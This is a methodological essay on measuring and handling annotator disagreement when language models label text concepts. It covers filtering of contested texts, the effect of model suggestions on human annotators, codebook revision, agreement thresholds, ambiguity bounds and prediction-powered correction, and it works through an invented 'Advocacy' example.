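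Models do not always agree closely with one another. People agreed almost perfectly about synchronous singing in Goodall and colleagues' descriptions of rituals, while the models often disagreed. Models that agree with one another can also differ from people in ways unrelated to following the majority. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, Omar and colleagues report a human alpha of only 0.20, and 10 of the 11 models they tested lowered it further.

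### Study designs that remove contested texts

Researchers can also remove disagreement, often for good reasons. The test set for *What are They Thinking?* contained only texts with confident human labels. The four annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 for both "ambition" and "envy". The researchers then dropped texts whose majority label was in doubt, including ties and many of the texts that annotators had flagged as borderline. They kept some three-to-one splits where no flag cast doubt on the majority label. This cut the texts for "ambition" from 397 to 360 and those for "envy" from 500 to 471. The model's accuracy on the remaining texts was 98% for "ambition" and 93% for "envy". The paper also reports 92% accuracy for two other concepts, "investigation" and "democracy", but only one person labelled the texts for each, so the researchers could not identify texts on which annotators disagreed.

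The filter probably has a modest effect on accuracy. If the model had got half the dropped texts right, its accuracy on all texts, including the dropped ones, would have been about 94% for "ambition" and 91% for "envy". If it had got every dropped text wrong, its accuracy would still have been 89% and 88%.

A later step removed more texts. The researchers had generated their main collection in pairs, with one text meant to show the concept and the other meant to lack it. They used the model to relabel both and kept only pairs that received opposite labels. This suited their purpose, which was to train simple detectors of each concept on clean examples. But the resulting dataset contains thousands of texts for "envy", each with a definite label, and doesn't show how common borderline cases were.

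In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label each text twice at a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the examples and labels on which both runs agreed.

The number of texts this filter removes depends on how much the model's labels vary between runs. If a model labels a text "yes" 60% of the time, two runs disagree 48% of the time, so the filter drops nearly half of such texts. If it labels a text "yes" 95% of the time, the filter drops about one in ten. The filter will therefore remove many contested texts if the model's labels vary most on those texts, but it will keep them all if the model gives each one the same label in every run. The agreement between runs will then make those texts look settled. Qwen2.5-14B comes close to this second case, since its labels for contested political texts rarely changed between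 runs.

Zhou and colleagues checked ChatGPT's labels for "service" in CEBaB against the human ones. The two matched 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% average agreement among the five people. But "service" in a restaurant is a fairly concrete concept, and ChatGPT also labelled 11 concepts in four other datasets without a similar check. One was "style" in shoe reviews. The words most closely associated with that label include "stylish" and "frumpy", but also "comfort". Many people would distinguish a comfortable shoe from a stylish one, and agreement between two ChatGPT runs can't reveal that objection.

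### Rating a label instead of choosing one

The seven raters for *CURE* scored GPT-4o's labels from 1 to 5 instead of choosing their own. The paper's "agreement rate" is the share of ratings above 3, which was 100% for Yelp and 70% for IMDB. A high rate can hide differences between the raters.

In an invented example, a film review discusses acting and plot equally. GPT-4o labels it "acting", and all seven raters give that label a 4 because it is accurate, though incomplete. The agreement rate is 100%. If the raters had chosen labels themselves, three might have written "acting" and four "plot". The model's label would then have matched fewer than half of theirs, and the review would have counted as contested.

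The IMDB figure shows that raters reject some labels, so the method can detect clear mistakes, but not cases where several labels are acceptable and the model has picked one. Ten texts from each dataset are also too few to estimate reliably how common either problem is.

### Labelling with the model's answer in view

In another common design, annotators see the model's labels and correct any that are wrong. Langner and colleagues tested whether this changes the result. Two people first checked DeepSeek-V3's labels on 40 text fragments, without definitions of the 24 qualities. Agreement between the two people, and between each person and the model, was 70% to 80%. The annotators then worked independently, without seeing the model's labels. The researchers report "only a slight decrease in agreement levels", but the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the model's labels for the remaining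 160 fragments.

In a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, Schroeder and colleagues found a very large difference between those who labelled the conversation excerpts without help and those who saw GPT-4's suggestions.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least four also gave | 24% | 56% to 65% |
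| GPT-4's labels that all five also gave | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover three ways of showing annotators the suggestions. In one, the annotators knew the suggestions came from AI and still followed them. GPT-4's labels stayed exactly the same, but its score rose by 0.32 because the human labels had changed.

The change also affected what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Unaided annotators applied "basing decisions on data", a reason for choosing whether to get vaccinated, to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. The unaided annotators may have overlooked some real cases, but the increase in agreement doesn't show whether they did, because showing five people the same suggestion makes their labels more alike whether or not the suggestion is right.

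Schroeder and colleagues provide much stronger evidence than Langner and colleagues, who had two annotators and 40 fragments and don't report the size of the decrease. Langner's annotators had also seen how the model labelled before they worked without its labels, so they may have started to label as it did. There was also less room for change, since people and the model still agreed fairly often when the labels were hidden, whereas Schroeder's unaided crowd confirmed only 40% of GPT-4's labels. Showing suggestions may do little harm when people would mostly have chosen the same labels anyway, but a team can only find that out by having people label some texts without suggestions.

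Suggestions from a model may not even save time. Schroeder's annotators spent 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

### When one consistent reading is enough

Many users want one label per text, not a record of disagreement, because they need single labels to count protests, sort reviews or train a classifier. Omar and colleagues say most annotation serves purposes like these. For such users, a model that applies one reading to every text may be better than three people who get tired and whose readings shift slightly from day to day.

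This is a good reply when the codebook has already settled what the name covers. ACLED's codebook requires at least three participants, so an annotator who labels a one-person vigil a protest is wrong, and a model that labels it correctly hides no disagreement worth keeping. Halterman and Keith limit their argument to tasks of this kind. The user still has to check that the model follows the codebook, because a model can apply a definition it learned in training just as consistently.

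The reply also works when most of the disagreement comes from mistakes. In the DICES-350 dataset, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple rules to each person's labels and found that some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. A single reading that leaves out those mistaken labels is an improvement.

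Other annotators in the same data understood the task but still disagreed with the expert labels. Some thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected to follow-up questions that kept a harmful topic going. The experts had labelled such responses safe, but the instructions didn't clearly settle either case. If a model had reproduced the experts' labels, the people who wrote the instructions would have had no reason to notice what they had left out.

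A single reading of a concept is also a poor choice when the labels are meant to represent people who read it differently. Oesterling and colleagues compared the overall majority's labels with those of groups defined by age, gender, education and race. For most groups, they found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe and the overall majority considered safe. A safety filter trained on the majority's labels would let the responses in those conversations through, and testing it against the same labels would not reveal the groups' objections.

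## Revising concept names and handling the disagreement that remains

A team can only repair disagreement that it has recorded, so revising a concept name starts with people who label the same texts separately. Nakamura and colleagues recommend coding a small random sample by hand, revising the codebook, using several models to find more difficult texts, and only then labelling the whole collection. Suppose a team follows this advice to find out how often politicians argue for causes on Facebook. It starts with the name "Advocacy" and LLooM's one-question codebook, which asks whether the text advocates for a cause or issue. (The team and its figures are invented.)

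Three people label the same 100 random posts without discussing them. They all say yes to 22 posts and all say no to 40. They split on the other 38, with two yeses on 20 posts and one yes on 18. Alpha across the 100 posts is 0.48. The team calculates alpha separately for each concept.

### Sorting the disagreements by cause

The annotators then read the 38 contested posts together and ask what they would have needed to know to agree.

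| What the posts have in common | Posts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks or praise for campaigners | 14 | Add a rule |
| A politician's promise to fund or defend something | 9 | Add a rule |
| Only a hint of an argument or request | 6 | State how much is enough |
| A slip by one annotator | 4 | Correct the label |
| Sarcasm or missing context | 3 | Leave the post contested |
| A programme that one annotator didn't know | 2 | Add a background note |

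The codebook caused the disagreement in the first three rows, which cover 29 of the 38 posts. Rewriting it can't do much to reduce the disagreement caused by slips and sarcasm.

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, built this kind of sorting into a procedure that they presented at HumEval, a workshop on human evaluation of language technology. It has six steps, numbered from zero:

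0. Choose a research question and derive the annotation task from it.
1. Write the guidelines, preferably with an "ambiguous" label, and ask annotators who use that label to state what is unclear.
2. Agree on what the key concepts mean.
3. Label the texts separately.
4. Compare the labels.
5. Find the cause of each disagreement and resolve it.

The fifth step distinguishes five causes of disagreement. The examples come from a project in which annotators scored paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for evidence about his theory of knowledge.

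| Cause | Example | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task or guidelines | Quine only reports other philosophers' views | New rule: such paragraphs are not evidence |
| Unequal background knowledge | "First philosophy" appears without explanation | Agree on its meaning, then rescore those paragraphs |
| Inconsistent labels | One annotator scored two equivalent paragraphs differently | The annotator corrects the score |
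| Different readings of the text | One annotator thought Quine was defending a view that the paragraph only mentions | The annotators give their reasons and settle on a score |
| Simple mistake | An annotator misscored an obvious paragraph | Correct the score |

If the guidelines change substantially, annotators may have to relabel everything, including texts they had agreed on, because that agreement may have depended on the old wording. Oortwijn and colleagues advise against discarding disputed texts or letting one person choose their labels, since both hide faults in the task.

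In the Quine project, kappa rose from about 0.65 to 1 after discussion. This is weak evidence that the guidelines had become clear, because discussing every disputed paragraph until everyone agrees produces a kappa of 1 even if the guidelines are unclear. Labelling new paragraphs would be a better test. A second team labelled journal articles without first defining "wide-scope claim". Its kappa was about 0.45 on the questions about such claims and 0.71 overall.

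Oortwijn and colleagues regard disagreement as a sign of a badly designed or described task, unless the researchers want to collect different viewpoints. Their second case only partly supports this. They attribute 62% of its disagreements to inconsistent annotators, 7% to simple mistakes, and 21% to an unclear task or guidelines. Vague guidelines may have caused some of the inconsistency, but the paper doesn't report how much.

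### Rewriting the codebook and testing it on new posts

Rules seem to help models more than definitions do. When Nakamura and colleagues varied their prompts, adding explicit classification rules raised agreement with human coders by about 3 percentage points, while adding a definition raised it by less than one. The "Advocacy" team therefore keeps its definition short and settles the common cases with rules:

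- **Definition:** the author argues for a cause, asks others to support it or promises to work for it.
- **Include:** promises to fund or defend a particular programme.
- **Exclude:** thanks or praise for campaigners, unless the post also argues, asks or promises.
- **Threshold:** one explicit clause is enough, but a hint is not.
- **Background:** look up any programme or bill you don't recognise.

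The post promising resources for Head Start now counts as advocacy, and the one crediting Pennsylvania Democrats with a success doesn't. A team that studies how politicians mobilise supporters might choose a narrower name, such as "Asks readers to act", which would exclude both. Changing the name is better when the codebook's rules depart from the name's ordinary meaning, because people who read a classifier's explanation may never see those rules.

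The team next labels 100 new random posts, because the annotators remember the old ones and wrote the rules to fit them. A newcomer also replaces one of the original annotators, in case the other two rely on something they discussed but never wrote down. All three say yes to 30 posts and no to 50, and they split on 20, with a yes majority on 10 of those. Alpha is 0.72. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.35 to 0.61 for the first round and 0.61 to 0.83 for the second, so the improvement is probably real, although the new alpha could still be below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667.

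An example can also settle a case, but it has to fit the rules. Nakamura and colleagues' revised "climate security" codebook excludes texts that discuss security separately from climate change. But one of its positive examples is a speech that only lists climate change alongside refugees, war and violence as challenges requiring urgent action. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the same passage ambiguous under the original study's definition. An annotator who reads a similar speech must choose between the rule and the example.

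### Using models to find more contested posts

Using the second codebook, the team has several models label another 1,000 posts. It drops any model that agrees with the annotators much less than they agree with one another, because that model's disagreements may only reflect poor reading. The annotators then label the posts on which the remaining models disagree most, without seeing the models' labels. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this over reading more random texts because these posts are more likely to expose gaps in the codebook. If many of them share a link to a petition without comment, for example, the team can add a rule for such posts and test it on another random sample.

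If the team chooses posts because models disagreed about them, it can't use those posts to estimate alpha or prevalence. The team should also read some posts on which the models agree, since models that share an assumption can agree about a post that people would disagree about.

### When to split a concept, drop it or stop revising

**Splitting** makes sense when annotators use two criteria, can apply each consistently and need both. "Advocacy" could become "Asks readers to act" and "Praises campaigners", and a concept bottleneck model could then give each its own weight. Similarly, *Choosing features for classifying multiword expressions* (2026) notes that when observers can't reproduce a feature defined by intuition, linguists often replace it with one or more features defined by explicit criteria. However, each new concept covers fewer texts, so estimating agreement on it requires a larger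 sample.

A team should drop a concept if nobody can state what it should include, if annotators can't find the information they need in the texts, or if agreement stays low after serious revision. If a classifier uses the concept, the team can also check whether removing it makes predictions worse. If it doesn't, and annotators apply the concept inconsistently, the team should drop it.

Nakamura and colleagues would stop revising when clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements. In practice, this happens when the remaining contested posts have so little in common that each would need its own rule. Halterman and Keith point out that clarifications that lengthen a codebook make a concept more precise but can also make models more likely to misapply it.

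### Agreement as an admission rule

Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, propose checking agreement before a feature enters a classifier. Two independent annotators who have only the feature's definition must reach a kappa of at least 0.70. The feature also must not restate the class being predicted, as "mentions sports terminology" would in a classifier for sports news. Wang, Xu and Yang check this by measuring the correlation between the feature's labels and the class labels.

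Their method, LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD), works as follows:

1. A language model reads texts with opposite class labels, after the first few features in closely matched pairs, and proposes a feature that might explain the difference. The feature is either a text pattern that software can search for, such as a final game score, or a rule that requires reading.
2. A second model labels the texts, and a third model from another company labels them again from the definition alone.
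3. The program discards the feature if the two sets of labels have a kappa below 0.70.
4. It keeps a surviving feature only if the feature improves predictions on held-out texts beyond what earlier features achieve.

The threshold has a statistical interpretation. Suppose both annotators have the same error rate $\eta$, err equally often on texts that do and don't have the feature, and make their errors independently. Then

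$$\eta \le \frac{1-\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

at any prevalence. With a kappa of 0.70, each annotator mislabels at most about 8% of texts. If the annotators share a misconception, however, their errors aren't independent and the limit doesn't hold.

Wang and colleagues compared LFD with the Text Bottleneck Model on ten classification tasks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, had almost the same mean for both methods (0.708 and 0.707). For two of the tasks, at least three people applied each definition to 25 texts.

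| Mean kappa | LFD | Text Bottleneck Model |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, all ten tasks | 0.97 | about 0.20 |
| Two people, sarcasm | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Two people, science and technology news | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Model and human majority, sarcasm | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Model and human majority, science and technology news | 0.84 | 0.43 |

On all ten tasks, other raters judged LFD's features less likely to give away the answer. LFD is slower and more expensive, at 3 to 10 hours and $5 to $15 per 1,000 texts, compared with $1 to $2 for the Text Bottleneck Model.

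The 0.97 is high partly because the program had already discarded features on which models disagreed. The Text Bottleneck Model's 0.20 is puzzling. None of its concepts passed the 0.70 threshold, not even "mention of athlete or sports team", which sounds easy to apply. Perhaps the two models used its response options differently.

The choice of annotators can also decide whether a concept passes. In the LLooM study, "Advocacy" would fail if the team compared the two human annotators with each other and pass if it compared the model with either of them. All four political concepts in that study would fail on the human comparison.

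### Whether the rule favours shallow concepts

An agreement test is easiest to pass when the labelling requires no judgement. LFD's text patterns automatically get a kappa of 1 because software gives the same labels every time. A rule that labelled posts "Advocacy" by keyword alone would pass for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues' results for science and technology news show signs of this problem. On the five LFD features that require reading, the average kappa was 0.75 between two models but only 0.39 between two people, slightly below the 0.45 for the Text Bottleneck Model's concepts. LFD's advantage with human readers on this task therefore seems to come from its text patterns. Five features and 25 texts are very few, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on agreement between models to admit concepts that require judgement.

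On sarcasm, LFD reached a balanced accuracy of 0.575, compared with 0.705 for the Text Bottleneck Model and 0.50 for guessing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their features lose information when the answer depends on tone and context. The comparison is a little unfair to LFD, because one of the Text Bottleneck Model's concepts, "mock sincerity", reached 0.713 alone, and raters thought it came close to restating the answer.

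The rule is still useful if a team applies it to revised concepts rather than first drafts. People should provide the labels for concepts that require reading, and the team should report agreement on these concepts separately from agreement on text patterns. If an important concept still falls short, the team can keep it and report the uncertainty.

### Bounds for texts without a settled label

The second round left the "Advocacy" team with 30 posts that the concept covers, 50 that it doesn't and 20 contested ones. Suppose both labels are defensible for all 20. Majority voting would put prevalence at 0.40, but Nakamura and colleagues propose giving the range that the contested texts allow. If $A_i$ is 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{Y}_i$ is the observed label, prevalence $\theta$ lies in

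$$\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i,\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big((1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i + A_i\big)\right]$$

Counting every ambiguous post as a no gives the lower bound, 30/100, and counting every one as a yes gives the upper bound, 50/100. Prevalence among these posts therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.50, and the width of that range, 0.20, is the share of posts that are ambiguous. If the 100 posts are a sample from a much larger collection, sampling error widens the range to roughly 0.21 to 0.60.

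To use the formula, the researcher must judge whether each text is ambiguous, because annotators can disagree by mistake or agree on a text that has another defensible label. Nakamura and colleagues recommend counting a text as ambiguous whenever the researcher can't rule out another label. Counting too many texts as ambiguous makes the range wider than necessary, while missing some can make it too narrow.

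Nobody can make that judgement for every post in a large collection, so the method estimates ambiguity from disagreement between models, measured for example by Gini impurity. People review a random sample to correct the estimate. If $\hat{A}_i$ is the estimate from the models and $S_i$ is 1 for a reviewed text, the corrected value is

$$\tilde{A}_i = \hat{A}_i + \frac{S_i}{\Pr(S_i=1)}(A_i-\hat{A}_i)$$

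Suppose we classify 15% of 10,000 posts as ambiguous using model disagreement. In a random sample of 200, the same method classifies 14% as ambiguous, while people classify 20% that way. Adding the 6-point difference to 15% gives a corrected share of 21%. Replacing $A_i$ with $\tilde{A}_i$ in the first formula gives the bounds for the collection. Because the reviewed sample is random, a poor signal from the models makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

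Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. The original study found that permanent members of the Security Council do this more than other countries and that small island states do it less. Nakamura and colleagues judged 24 of 200 reviewed speech segments ambiguous, then had seven models label all 4,525 segments. According to the bounds, different defensible labels could reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

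This result is very cautious because, to find the extremes, the method labels each ambiguous segment in whichever way moves the estimate furthest. It can label the same borderline phrase yes when France uses it and no when Fiji does, which no consistent codebook would do. A team could instead write each defensible reading as a rule, relabel the ambiguous texts under each rule and report all the results. The range of those results would usually be narrower, but it would leave out any reading the team hadn't thought of.

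### Correcting a model with human labels

Prediction-powered inference deals with a different problem, which is that a model sometimes mislabels texts that have a correct label. It combines model labels for the whole collection with human labels for a random sample. If $f(X_i)$ is the model's label for text $i$ and people have labelled $n$ of the $N$ texts, the estimate of prevalence is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j)-Y_j\big)$$

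The second term is the model's average error on the human sample. Suppose a model labels 35% of 10,000 posts yes. In a random sample of 500, it labels 36% yes and people label 40% yes, so the corrected estimate is 4 points higher than the model's 35%, or 39%. If the model's labels differ from the human labels on 10% of the sample, the 95% interval is about 36% to 42%. Using only the 500 human labels, the interval would be 36% to 44%. Halterman and Keith recommend combining human and model labels this way because it is much cheaper than labelling everything by hand and corrects the model's errors.

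The correction assumes that the human labels are right. If an incomplete codebook leads people to give labels $\tilde{Y}$ instead of the intended $Y$, the model's average cancels out of the formula and the estimate converges to the average of $\tilde{Y}$. A better model makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

In their protest simulation, Halterman and Keith used design-based supervised learning (DSL), a related correction for regressions, with 10,000 model labels and 1,000 expert labels in each of 250 runs. A peaceful protest raised the outcome by 1 and a violent event lowered it by 5. With a codebook that excluded violence, the estimates averaged the true effect of 1, and a more accurate model made them less variable. With the codebook that didn't mention violence, DSL did not remove the bias. The simulation's settings imply an average estimate of about −0.54, so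 the researcher would wrongly conclude that peaceful protests lower the outcome.

Ambiguity-aware bounds might not catch this either. If all the experts assume that violent events count, they may not mark any as ambiguous, so someone has to notice that the codebook doesn't mention violence.

### What to pass to a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model needs a value for every concept, even for texts on which annotators disagree. Suppose three of five annotators say that "Advocacy" covers a post. The concept has a weight of 2, the model's other terms add up to −0.5, and the model predicts positive if the total is above 0.

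| Value for "Advocacy" | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, 1 | 1.5 | Positive |
| Proportion of yes labels, 0.6 | 0.7 | Positive |
| "Unclear", with its own weight of 0.4 | −0.1 | Negative |
| Minority label, 0 | −0.5 | Negative |

The majority label is easy to read, but it is the same for this post as for one that all five annotators marked yes. The proportion preserves the difference, but it is noisy when there are few annotators, and a reader may take 0.6 to mean that the post mildly advocates something. An "unclear" value shows that the label isn't settled. It should have its own weight, because scoring it as 0 would group unclear posts with clear noes. If few training texts are unclear, though, the model can't estimate that weight well.

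New texts arrive without human labels, so a language model has to supply the same kind of value the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on proportions of human labels may do badly if it later receives the language model's probabilities, which often differ from those proportions.

Wang and Li provide the closest evidence on proportions. They tested whether a model's full probabilities are more useful than its top label in regressions where the concept was the outcome, whereas in a bottleneck it is an input. Without human correction, the probabilities gave smaller errors in five of nine comparisons across models and datasets. After correction with a sample of human labels, they gave smaller errors in all nine. Errors fell by 3% to 21% with a simple correction like prediction-powered inference and by 1% to 4% with DSL. On hate speech, however, the simple correction gave larger errors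 for two of the three models than using the same human labels alone. Probabilities seem worth keeping when a team can check them against human labels, but these results don't show that the probabilities improve a bottleneck's predictions.

Whichever value the team chooses, it can run the classifier on each contested text twice, once with the concept set to 0 and once with it set to 1. If the prediction stays the same, the disagreement doesn't affect the outcome for that text. If the prediction changes, as it does for this post, the team can show the user both predictions or send the text to a person.
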